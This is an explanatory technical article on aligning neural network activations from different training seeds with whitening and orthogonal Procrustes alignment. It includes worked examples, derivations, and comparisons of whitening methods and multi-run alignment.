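# Comparing neural network representations across training seeds with whitening and orthogonal Procrustes alignment

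## Why can activations from two training runs not be compared coordinate by coordinate?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input are its activations, and together they make up the network's internal representation of that input. Training begins with random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs are good enough. Training the same network twice with different random numbers usually produces two networks that perform about equally well, but their activations can look unrelated when compared side by side.

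Activations from two training runs cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate because a hidden layer can store the same information in many different coordinate systems, and the randomness of training largely determines which one a given run ends up with. Whitening followed by orthogonal Procrustes alignment puts the two networks into shared coordinates. Whitening equalizes the scales and removes the correlations within each network's activations. Procrustes alignment then finds the rotation or reflection that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's.

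### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In a training run, the seed normally determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and any other randomness, such as dropout (switching off randomly chosen units at each step). "Across seeds" means between runs that differ only in the seed.

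Which sources of randomness a seed controls depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three "seeds" saw the examples in the same order. Fixing the order only slightly reduces how much the loss (the error that training minimizes) varies between runs, at least in the small language models tested in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). With five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed, so either source alone produced most of the spread.

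Two runs with different random initializations start from essentially unrelated weights. For versions of the language model Pythia-160M, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured a distance between initial weights of about √2 times their norm, the same ratio as for two perpendicular vectors of equal length. After training, the networks can still perform almost equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from four random initializations, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They then asked whether the four networks had also learned the same features.

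### Activations, covariance and rotation

To compare the internal representations of two networks, a researcher feeds both the same n inputs and records the activations of one layer in each. Each network's recorded values form an activation matrix H with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per hidden coordinate, or unit. Column 17 contains the activation of unit 17 for every input.

Suppose a layer has two units and the rows for four inputs are (1, 2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, −2). Each column averages zero. The variance of a column is its average squared difference from its mean, here 1 for the first unit and 2 for the second. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their differences from their means, here (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For columns that average zero, it equals HᵀH/n, where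 Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged. In this example, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. It always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the scale of the units, so Li and colleagues also used it to compare units across networks, taking one column from each.

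An orthogonal matrix Q is a square matrix with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects a set of points and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. A 45-degree clockwise rotation moves the point (1, 1) to (√2, 0). Both coordinates change, but the point is still √2 from the origin.

### One function, many coordinates

Let h be the column of activations that a layer produces for one input, and suppose the next step reads it linearly, computing y = Wh + c with a weight matrix W and a constant c. Take any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect another matrix D⁻¹ exactly undoes. Replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The new output is

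(WD⁻¹)(Dh) + c = W(D⁻¹D)h + c = Wh + c,

which is the old output, for every input. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this as a formal proposition. In the activation matrix, where inputs are rows, the same change turns H into HDᵀ.

The simplest case is the two-layer linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x, which *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also starts from. Replacing W₁ with DW₁ and W₂ with W₂D⁻¹, where D is an invertible matrix, changes the weights but not the function. Suppose the input has two features, each either 1 or −1, the hidden layer copies them, and the output is 3 times the first hidden unit plus the second. The table gives this network and four others with exactly the same outputs.

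| | Original | Reordered | Rotated 45° | Rescaled | General linear | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Input 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) | (2, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| Input 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (−2, 0.5) | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Input 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−2, −0.5) | (−1, −2) | −4 |
| Output weights | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2.83, −1.41) | (1.5, 2) | (−2, 3) | |
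| Correlation of unit 1 with the original's unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | |

If the original and the reordered network came from two training runs, a researcher correlating unit 1 with unit 1 would find zero correlation and might wrongly conclude that the networks had learned different things. Such a swap is plausible because, as Li and colleagues point out, the units of a layer start out interchangeable, so any solution that training finds has equivalents with the units in another order.

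Reordering the units is the mildest change, and matching the columns undoes it. Matching can't undo the change in the rotated network, because each new unit is a mix of both original units and correlates with each at 0.71 or −0.71. Rescaling multiplies each unit by its own factor, which keeps its correlation with the original unit at 1 but changes the distances between inputs. Input 1 is equally far from inputs 2 and 3 in the original network, but four times as far from input 3 as from input 2 in the rescaled one. The general invertible change both mixes the units and alters distances.

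*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, classifies reordering coordinates as a special case of an orthogonal transformation. Orthogonal transformations preserve all distances and angles between the activations for different inputs, while general linear changes usually preserve neither. Still, any invertible linear change can be broken down into a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of each coordinate, and a second rotation or reflection.

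Cain applied the general change to trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden activations (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. Roughly one or two of each input's ten nearest neighbors also changed. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, cosine similarity changed less, by 0.05, and about the same number of neighbors changed. Cosine similarities and nearest neighbors in a hidden layer therefore depend partly on coordinates that the output does not constrain.

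### Why physicists' word "gauge" fits

An electrician can call any point in a circuit zero volts, because only differences in voltage drive a current. The choice changes every voltage on the diagram but doesn't affect the circuit. Physicists call this kind of choice a gauge. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, notes that many settings of a network's weights describe the same function, just as many configurations of a field describe the same physical state in a gauge theory.

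In a neural network, a gauge is a choice of coordinates for a layer that one can change without affecting the output, as long as later weights change to compensate. A gauge fix is a rule that selects one of these equivalent sets of coordinates, so that comparisons between runs have a definite meaning. Terin gives the example of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, and Terin's rule picks the scale at which the two sets of weights are equally large. Cain notes that whitening is also a gauge fix.

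The analogy with physics is loose because a physical gauge transformation can vary from place to place, whereas here a single matrix D applies to every input. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) takes inspiration from the same physics but explicitly does not claim a gauge symmetry in the field theorist's sense. The useful part of the analogy is the idea of removing redundant degrees of freedom before interpreting what is left.

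*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what determines a run's gauge in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. All the best solutions on a given dataset differ only by a gauge, the choice of coordinates for the compressed representation. An idealized, continuous form of gradient descent keeps a certain combination of the two matrices constant throughout training, so the random initialization determines how the final coordinates are stretched. More data does not remove this dependence. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the freedom to stretch and leaves only rotations and reflections. Several of the theory's predictions failed on networks that break its assumptions, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how any large model behaves.

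Real networks also restrict this freedom, because the derivation covers only the map applied to h. Earlier layers must be able to produce Dh, and a layer of ReLU units cannot output the negative numbers that most rotations would require. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) makes this point about ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and concludes that its freedom to rotate is only approximate. That freedom is still large in practice. Same-numbered coordinates in the network's last hidden layer correlated at 0.003 across seeds before alignment and at 0.813 after it.

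Two runs can also differ in ways that no change of gauge explains, because the gauge argument is exact only when they compute the same function. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, varying only initialization and data order. The final losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained each model further on a new task, computing angles between lines that join cities, and tested it on combinations of regions that the new training had kept apart. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A rotation of the hidden layer is unlikely to have caused this spread, because plain gradient descent works the same way in rotated coordinates. Stretching might account for some of it, and the study does not isolate its effect. Many of these runs had probably learned maps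 of the world that differ by more than a change of gauge.

### Saliency scores across seeds

A saliency score measures how strongly an output depends on a single quantity, such as an input pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word), or a hidden coordinate. The simplest version is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes slightly. Other methods hide part of the input and record how much the output changes. Researchers usually care about which pixels or units rank highest, and offer that ranking as an explanation of what the network relies on.

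An explanation drawn from one network may describe the task or an accident of that training run, and the obvious way to find out is to retrain with another seed. *Position* (2026), a paper urging the study of training dynamics, points out that researchers who identify a circuit (a group of components responsible for some behavior) in one model typically do not know whether it exists under a different seed. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) argue in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* that if one architecture gives inconsistent explanations when retrained, it is hard to treat any of them as relevant to human perception.

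Studies so far give mixed answers on whether explanations of a model's predictions stay stable across training seeds. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained classifiers of handwritten digits and chest X-rays with different seeds, dropout rates or data orders, then measured how easily a simple classifier could tell which of two models an explanation came from. On their scale, where 100% means the explanations are indistinguishable, neural networks averaged about 33%. Support vector machines, an older method with much less randomness in training, reached 94%. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that saliency maps were typically stable across seeds within an architecture, but they retrained only a small final part of an otherwise frozen network, so their runs shared most of their weights. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*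 (2025) tested whether the explanation method itself was unstable, and found that changing the model's seed shifted the importance scores a great deal, much more than changing the explainer's seed did.

All three studies scored input features, such as the top left pixel, which are the same for every network. Hidden coordinates with the same index need not correspond across runs. In the table above, the gradient of the output is 3 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2 in the original network, but 1 for unit 1 and 3 for unit 2 in the reordered one. Ranking the units by gradient therefore gives opposite orders, even though the two networks compute the same function.

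## How do whitening and Procrustes alignment put two runs in the same coordinates?

The procedure first whitens both runs' activations, then uses orthogonal Procrustes alignment to match one run to the other. The alignment can only rotate and reflect, so any rescaling has to happen in the whitening step.

### The procedure step by step

Two runs, a and b, have layers of the same width d. Run b is the reference run, which supplies the shared coordinates.

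1. Feed the same n inputs through both networks and record the activation matrices H_a and H_b, with the rows in the same order.
2. Subtract from every column its mean.
3. Compute the covariance matrix S of each run.
4. Whiten each run by multiplying its centred activations by the inverse square root of its own covariance matrix: Z = (H − mean) S^(−1/2).
5. Compute the d-by-d matrix Z_aᵀZ_b and its singular value decomposition, Z_aᵀZ_b = ULVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and L is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values.
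6. Set Q = UVᵀ and compare Z_aQ with Z_b, column by column.

Step 2 removes any shift between the two clouds of points. If the alignment could also translate one cloud, the best translation would always move its mean onto the other's, as *LDLE* (2021) derives. Subtracting both means at the start has the same effect.

The covariance matrix S has d perpendicular principal directions, and each eigenvalue of S is the variance of the activations along one of them. Multiplying by S^(−1/2) in step 4 divides the activations along each principal direction by their standard deviation along that direction and leaves the directions unchanged. In the digit classifier that Cain studied, the eigenvalues ran from about 0.015 to 36.6, so the variance along the strongest direction was over two thousand times the variance along the weakest. After whitening, the eigenvalues differed from one by about 0.000006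 on average. Step 4 fails if any direction has no variance, and very small eigenvalues also cause problems, so researchers often whiten only partially or drop the weakest directions.

The result is a fixed map that also works on new inputs. It subtracts run a's mean, multiplies by run a's S^(−1/2), and then multiplies by Q. To express the result in the original units of run b, the reference run, a researcher multiplies by the square root of run b's covariance matrix and adds run b's mean. *SEMASIA* (2026), a dataset of representations from many models, whitens, aligns and then undoes the whitening for most of the alignment methods it compares. It whitens first to put the two sides on equal terms by removing their own scales and correlations, and to make the estimate of the map more stable.

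### Four points, worked in full

Suppose two runs encode the same two features, and four inputs have the feature values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Run A multiplies these points by diag(3, 1), which triples the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. Run B multiplies each point, written as a row, by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which rotates the square formed by the points by 45 degrees and enlarges it by a factor of √2.

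| Features | Run A | Run B | A, rotated only | A, whitened | B, whitened | A, whitened and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (2, 0) | (2.83, 1.41) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−2.83, −1.41) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1.41, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −2) | (−1.41, −2.83) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, −1.41) |

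All the columns already average zero. In the raw activations, the first coordinates are 3, 3, −3, −3 in run A and 0, 2, −2, 0 in run B. Their covariance is (0 + 6 + 6 + 0)/4 = 3 and their standard deviations are 3 and √2, so their correlation is 3/(3√2) ≈ 0.71.

Without whitening, we apply steps 5 and 6 directly to the raw activations. We divide by n = 4 to keep the numbers small, so H_aᵀH_b/4 has rows (3, 3) and (−1, 1). These rows are perpendicular, with lengths 3√2 and √2, so the singular values are 4.24 and 1.41, U is the identity, and Vᵀ consists of the two rows scaled to length one. Q therefore has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is a rotation by 45 degrees. Run A's first coordinates become 1.41, 2.83, −2.83, −1.41. Their covariance with run B's is 2.83 and their standard deviation is √5, which gives a correlation of 2.83/(√5 × √2) = 0.89.

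The rotation is correct, but the correlation is still below 1 because run A's points form a long rectangle and run B's form a square, and no rotation turns one into the other.

Neither run has correlated units here, so whitening only rescales them. Run A's covariance matrix is diag(9, 1), so whitening divides its first coordinate by 3, which restores the square. Run B's covariance matrix is diag(2, 2), so whitening divides both its coordinates by √2. Z_aᵀZ_b/4 now has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both its singular values are 1. Q is the same 45-degree rotation as before, but it now maps every point of run A exactly onto its partner in run B, so the first coordinates correlate at 1.

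### Why whitening alone is not enough

After whitening but before rotation, the first coordinates of the four points are 1, 1, −1, −1 in one run and 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 in the other. They correlate at 0.71, no better than the raw activations. The points in each run form a square with identity covariance, but one square is rotated 45 degrees relative to the other.

If Z has covariance I and R is any orthogonal matrix, then ZR has covariance RᵀIR = I, so every rotation of whitened data is still white. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, note that a matrix W whitens activations written as columns with covariance S whenever WᵀW = S⁻¹, and that infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. Whitening therefore fixes the scale of the coordinates but not their orientation.

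Whitening leaves the choice of rotation open, and other methods use that choice for different purposes. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) whitens a layer during training and then rotates it so that, for example, pictures of airplanes score highly along one chosen axis. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026) chooses the rotation that best matches each whitened coordinate to an observed variable, such as a clinical measurement. Its solution is the Procrustes formula with the observed variables in place of the second run.

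### Why UVᵀ is the best rotation

Write ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and tr M for its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The alignment should make ‖Z_aQ − Z_b‖² as small as possible, and expanding the square gives

‖Z_aQ − Z_b‖² = ‖Z_a‖² + ‖Z_b‖² − 2 tr(QᵀZ_aᵀZ_b).

The first two terms do not depend on Q, because an orthogonal transformation leaves lengths unchanged. The best Q is therefore the one that makes the trace as large as possible. Substitute ULVᵀ for Z_aᵀZ_b and move Vᵀ from the end of the product to the front, which never changes a trace. With l₁, l₂ and so on for the singular values,

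tr(QᵀULVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUL) = m₁₁l₁ + m₂₂l₂ + … ,

where m₁₁, m₂₂ and so on are the diagonal entries of M = VᵀQᵀU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, M is orthogonal too. Its columns have length one, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The singular values are never negative, so the sum can be at most l₁ + l₂ + … , and it reaches that value when M is the identity. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives Q = UVᵀ.

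Myronenko and Song (2009), in *On the closed-form solution of the rotation matrix arising in computer vision*, trace the result to Green, who solved a special case in 1952, and Schönemann, who solved it for arbitrary matrices in 1966. Later authors rediscovered it several times. Schönemann used calculus with Lagrange multipliers, a derivation Crosilla reviews in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*. The trace argument is shorter. Ten Berge (1977) used a similar argument in *Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation for Two or More Matrices* to prove that Q is optimal if and only if QᵀZ_aᵀZ_b is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

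The test is worth running because it is easy to compute the transpose of the right matrix by mistake. The formula depends on which run is rotated. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) rotate the second matrix onto the first, which requires VUᵀ. Their proof derives VUᵀ, but the lemma above it gives UVᵀ. In the four-point example, using Qᵀ instead of Q rotates run A's square 45 degrees in the wrong direction, and the correlation between the two runs' first coordinates drops from 1 to 0.

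### When there is more than one best Q

The best Q is unique exactly when Z_aᵀZ_b has full rank, meaning that none of its singular values is zero. Repeated singular values don't affect uniqueness. In the example, both singular values equal 1, so software could return many different pairs of U and V, but every pair gives the same product UVᵀ.

If exactly one singular value is zero, some direction in run a is uncorrelated with everything in run b. Flipping its sign doesn't change the fit, so there are two best solutions. If two or more are zero, there are infinitely many, because the unmatched directions can rotate among themselves without changing the fit.

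Q cannot be unique when there are too few inputs. After centring, n inputs span at most n − 1 directions, so a layer of 512 units needs at least 513 inputs for a unique Q. Ordinary whitening also fails with fewer than 513. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which moves the last layer of one trained network into another's coordinates, likewise notes that the calibration inputs determine its map only on the directions that their activations span. The map's effect on activations outside those directions is arbitrary. Even a unique Q can be unreliable, because sampling noise determines part of the rotation when some singular values are close to zero.

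### Reflections

An orthogonal matrix is either a rotation, with determinant 1, or includes a reflection, with determinant −1. The formula UVᵀ can give either. To permit only rotations, the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm checks the determinant of UVᵀ and, if it is −1, reverses the sign of the last column of U, which belongs to the smallest singular value. The largest achievable trace then falls by twice that singular value. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (2019) proves the algorithm correct using only basic linear algebra. The algorithm suits problems such as finding a camera's position and orientation, as in *Camera Pose Revisited* (2026), because a camera can rotate but cannot be reflected.

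Hidden layers have no such restriction on reflections. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but the swap is a reflection, with determinant −1. An alignment limited to rotations therefore cannot undo it.

In a small layer, allowing only rotations can make the alignment useless. Suppose run B in the four-point example had its second coordinate multiplied by −1. With reflections allowed, the whitened runs still match perfectly. With rotations only, the correlations of the two coordinates average zero for every rotation, so no rotation is better than another. Myronenko and Song show that the best rotation is not unique in two cases: when Z_aᵀZ_b has a negative determinant and a repeated smallest singular value, as it does here, and when two or more of its singular values are zero.

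Forbidding reflections lowers the average correlation on the fitting data by at most 2/d, where d is the number of units in the layer. For a layer of 512 units, that is 0.004. Even though the effect is this small, there is no reason to forbid reflections when comparing training runs.

### ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening

Multiplying by S^(−1/2) is one way to whiten, called ZCA or Mahalanobis whitening. PCA whitening rotates the data onto its principal directions, orders them by variance, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) explains that ZCA does the same and then rotates back to the original axes. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix T with TTᵀ = S⁻¹, so each new coordinate mixes a different number of the old ones, and the last is the last original coordinate rescaled.

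Kessy and colleagues compared the methods on a dataset of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. The table shows how strongly each whitened coordinate correlates with the measurement in the same position.

| | ZCA | PCA | Cholesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Sepal width | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Petal length | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Petal width | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

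ZCA whitening keeps every coordinate recognizable because, as Kessy and colleagues prove, it changes the data less than any other whitening method, measured by total squared distance. They prefer a variant that standardizes each column first and maximizes the summed correlation between the whitened and original coordinates. PCA whitening puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates, and the later ones lose their connection to any single measurement. Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the columns, which makes sense for a time series but little sense for the units of a layer.

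Without a Procrustes step, the choice of whitening transform would matter a great deal when comparing runs. PCA whitening gives each run an ordered set of axes, but matching them by rank is unreliable because the sign of each principal direction is arbitrary and two directions with similar variances can swap ranks between runs. In the four-point example, run B has equal variance in all directions, so its principal directions are not defined.

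After Procrustes alignment, the choice of whitening affects only the axes, and only through the reference run. Any other whitening of run a is Z_aR for some orthogonal R. The alignment then finds RᵀQ instead of Q, which gives the same aligned run because Z_aR · RᵀQ = Z_aQ. Changing the whitening of the reference run rotates both aligned runs together. The singular values, total error and average correlation stay the same, but the axes change, and so does the meaning of "coordinate 17". ZCA is the sensible choice for the reference run because its coordinate 17 still resembles unit 17 of the reference network.

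### What the aligned correlation measures

Canonical correlation analysis finds a pair of directions, one in each of two datasets, along which the datasets correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ_d are the singular values of the whitened cross-covariance, Z_aᵀZ_b/n. Williams and colleagues show that a change of variables turns the method into a Procrustes problem on whitened data.

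The average correlation after alignment is the mean of these numbers. Rotating whitened data leaves it white, so every column of Z_aQ and of Z_b has mean zero and variance one. The correlation between the two versions of column j is then just their average product, which is entry j on the diagonal of QᵀZ_aᵀZ_b/n. Adding up the diagonal gives a trace, and by the proof above the best Q makes that trace equal to the sum of the singular values. Dividing by d,

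average correlation = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_d)/d.

The squared error carries the same information. Averaged over all entries, it is 2 minus twice the mean canonical correlation.

Each column's correlation with its counterpart in the reference run is a weighted average of all the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, so it generally doesn't match any single one. The weights depend on how the reference run's axes are oriented relative to the canonical directions. If the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.5 and the axes lie halfway between the canonical directions, both columns correlate at 0.75. A perfectly shared feature and a half-shared one can therefore look like two moderately shared ones. Comparing Z_aU with Z_bV recovers the canonical pairs, but requires new coordinates for each pair of runs.

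The equality holds only on the inputs used for the fit. On other inputs the whitening is no longer exact and Q is no longer the best choice, so the correlation must be measured again. In their study of ResNet-18, Li and Ni fitted Q on half of the test images and computed the correlation on the other half, although they standardized each column rather than whitening fully. The correlation stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they varied the share of images used for fitting from 25% to 75%.

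### More than two runs

With several seeds, the simplest plan is to pick one reference run and align each of the others to it. All the runs then share the reference run's coordinates, so any two can be compared. But if run 1 is the reference, runs 2 and 3 are each fitted to it and not to each other, so their measured agreement cannot exceed what a direct alignment would give. An unusual reference run lowers measured agreement across all the runs.

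Generalized Procrustes analysis aligns the runs to a consensus, their common average, instead of to a single reference run. Gower (1975), in *Generalized procrustes analysis*, proposed moving all the configurations at once to minimize their squared distances from this average. There is no closed-form solution for three or more runs, so the usual method aligns every run to the current average, recomputes the average from the aligned runs, and repeats until little changes.

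Three recent papers apply this to neural networks, but they mostly compare different models rather than different seeds, and they centre the data instead of whitening it. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) repeats the two steps until the objective changes by less than 10⁻⁸ or 50 rounds have passed. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) starts from the average of all the models' activations and notes that the procedure reaches a local minimum, which may not be the best solution overall. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) adds a correction after the rotations for the differences in direction that remain.

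Starting from the plain average of the runs can leave them poorly aligned. If two runs each have a single white coordinate and these are correlated at −0.5, their average correlates positively with both. Aligning each run to the average therefore flips neither, and the procedure stops at −0.5, even though flipping one run would give +0.5. Ten Berge identified this flaw and recommended aligning each run in turn to the sum of all the others, which correctly aligns the two runs in this example. Aligning all the other runs to one run before computing the first average also avoids the problem.

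Even the best joint solution may not align every pair. Ten Berge constructed three matrices in which the first and second each match the third perfectly without rotation, but match each other only after a change of sign. Whatever the rotations, at least one pair must disagree. Joint solutions do better on real data. The sum of the best fits for each separate pair is an upper bound on the fit of any joint solution, and in a comparison on 52 sets of matrices that Ten Berge cites, his procedure always came within 4% of that bound. The same bound is easy to compute for a set of seeds, to check how close their joint alignment comes to it.

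The consensus also has no natural axes, because rotating all the runs together doesn't change the fit. A researcher who wants to discuss individual coordinates still has to choose an orientation, for instance by rotating the consensus to align with one run's whitened units.

### Layers of unequal width, and cost

Runs that differ only in the seed have layers of equal width, but different layers or models can differ in width. One solution is to reduce both representations to the same number of principal directions. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* does this, using 100 directions for its held-out tests and 200 for its released version. The other is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, as *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* does. This padding has to come after whitening, because columns of zeros have no variance and cannot be whitened.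 With either method, the number of non-zero canonical correlations cannot exceed the width of the narrower layer, and the average should be taken over that width.

Aligning two runs takes little compute. Williams and colleagues report that the running time of a Procrustes alignment is proportional to nd² + d³, where the first term comes from multiplying the activation matrices and the second from the singular value decomposition. Whitening adds steps of the same order. For 10,000 inputs and 512 units, nd² is about 2.6 billion and d³ about 0.13 billion, so an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. Ten seeds need nine alignments to a single reference run, or 45 to align every pair.

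Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position of an image, so treating each filter at each position as a separate unit makes d very large. Williams and colleagues instead treat each position in each image as a separate row, so that d is only the number of filters and the same Q applies everywhere in the image. For an 8-by-8 grid with 256 filters, this reduces d from 16,384 to 256, and the d³ term by a factor of about 262,000.

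## Which differences between runs does each step remove, and which does it leave?

Centring, whitening and Procrustes alignment together remove any difference between two runs that consists of an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Each step alone removes much less. Nonlinear differences remain after all three steps, and the choice of shared axes is still arbitrary. Whitening also discards information about how much the activations vary in each direction, which may or may not be a loss.

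### One step at a time

If one run's activations are an altered copy of the other's, centring undoes only a shift, meaning a constant added to all of a unit's activations.

Dividing a whole activation matrix by its overall size removes a difference in overall scale. Standardising, which divides each unit by its own standard deviation, also removes differences in scale between units. Unlike whitening, however, standardising can turn a difference that a rotation could remove into one that no rotation can. In the four-point example, run A's points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) form a long rectangle, and Procrustes alignment alone matches them perfectly to a copy rotated by 45 degrees. Standardising first turns the original into a square but leaves the copy a long rectangle, because the copy's two units have equal variance. The best average correlation then falls from 1 to 0.89. Li and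 Ni standardised their ResNet-18 activations in this way, so preprocessing may explain part of the gap between their 0.813 and a perfect match.

Procrustes alignment of centred activations undoes rotations, reflections and reorderings of the units. It cannot stretch the activations, so it leaves all differences in relative scale.

Whitening alone exactly removes a difference in overall scale. It removes separate rescaling of the units only when the units are uncorrelated, and it doesn't remove rotation. Let H be the first run's centred activations, S their covariance, and HQ the second run's centred activations, where Q is a rotation. The second run's covariance is then QᵀSQ, whose inverse square root is QᵀS^(−1/2)Q. Whitening turns the first run's activations into Z = HS^(−1/2) and the second's into HQ · QᵀS^(−1/2)Q = ZQ, so the two runs still differ by the rotation Q.

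The table shows which differences each procedure removes, assuming that it starts by centring.

| Difference between the runs | Centring only | Standardising | Procrustes alone | Whitening alone | Whitening and Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall scale | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate scale for each unit | No | Yes | No | Only if uncorrelated | Yes |
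| Order of the units | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rotation or reflection | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any invertible linear map | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nonlinear map | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rotation that varies with the input | No | No | No | No | No |
| Feature that only one run has | No | No | No | No | No |

### Why whitening turns every linear difference into a rotation

Let H be one run's activation matrix and let the other's be H′ = HA + b, where A is any invertible d-by-d matrix and b is a shift that is the same for every input. Centring removes b. Write H₀ for the centred version of H, so that the centred version of H′ is H₀A. If S is the covariance of the first run, the covariance of the second is AᵀSA, and whitening the second run gives

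Z′ = H₀A(AᵀSA)^(−1/2).

The first run's whitened activations are Z = H₀S^(−1/2), so H₀ = ZS^(1/2). Substituting this gives

Z′ = ZR, where R = S^(1/2)A(AᵀSA)^(−1/2).

The matrix R is orthogonal, because

RᵀR = (AᵀSA)^(−1/2) · AᵀSA · (AᵀSA)^(−1/2) = I.

The two whitened runs therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection R, however strongly A stretches or mixes the units. Procrustes alignment finds R exactly. Since ZᵀZ/n = I, the whitened cross-covariance ZᵀZ′/n equals R. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so UVᵀ = R, and ZR equals Z′ for every input.

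The "general linear" network in the first section's table is a small test, with an A whose rows are (0, 1) and (1, 1) and an original network with identity covariance. The formula gives an R with rows (−0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.45), which is a reflection. The first units of the two networks correlate at 0 before any processing, at −0.45 after whitening, and at 1 after Procrustes alignment.

*AdvFD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses the same result to make a loss independent of the linear coordinates of its features. It also notes that the result requires exact whitening. In practice, researchers often add a small constant ε to the variances to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), for example, regularises the covariance or correlation matrix for every whitening method it compares. The resulting relative error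 in each direction is roughly proportional to ε divided by the variance in that direction. In Cain's digit classifier, whose smallest variance was about 0.015, an ε of 0.001 would leave the weakest direction about 3% too small after whitening. An ε of 0.015 would leave it 29% too small but would hardly change the strongest direction.

### The shared axes still come from the reference run

The procedure leaves the orientation of the axes shared by two aligned runs arbitrary. If Z_aQ matches Z_b, then Z_aQR matches Z_bR equally well for any orthogonal matrix R. The axes come from the reference run, so changing the reference changes them. In the four-point example, the first aligned coordinate's correlation with the first feature is 1 in both runs when run A is the reference, but only 0.71 in both when run B is. Canonical correlations and distances between inputs don't depend on the choice of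 reference, but the values of individual coordinates and their saliency ranks do.

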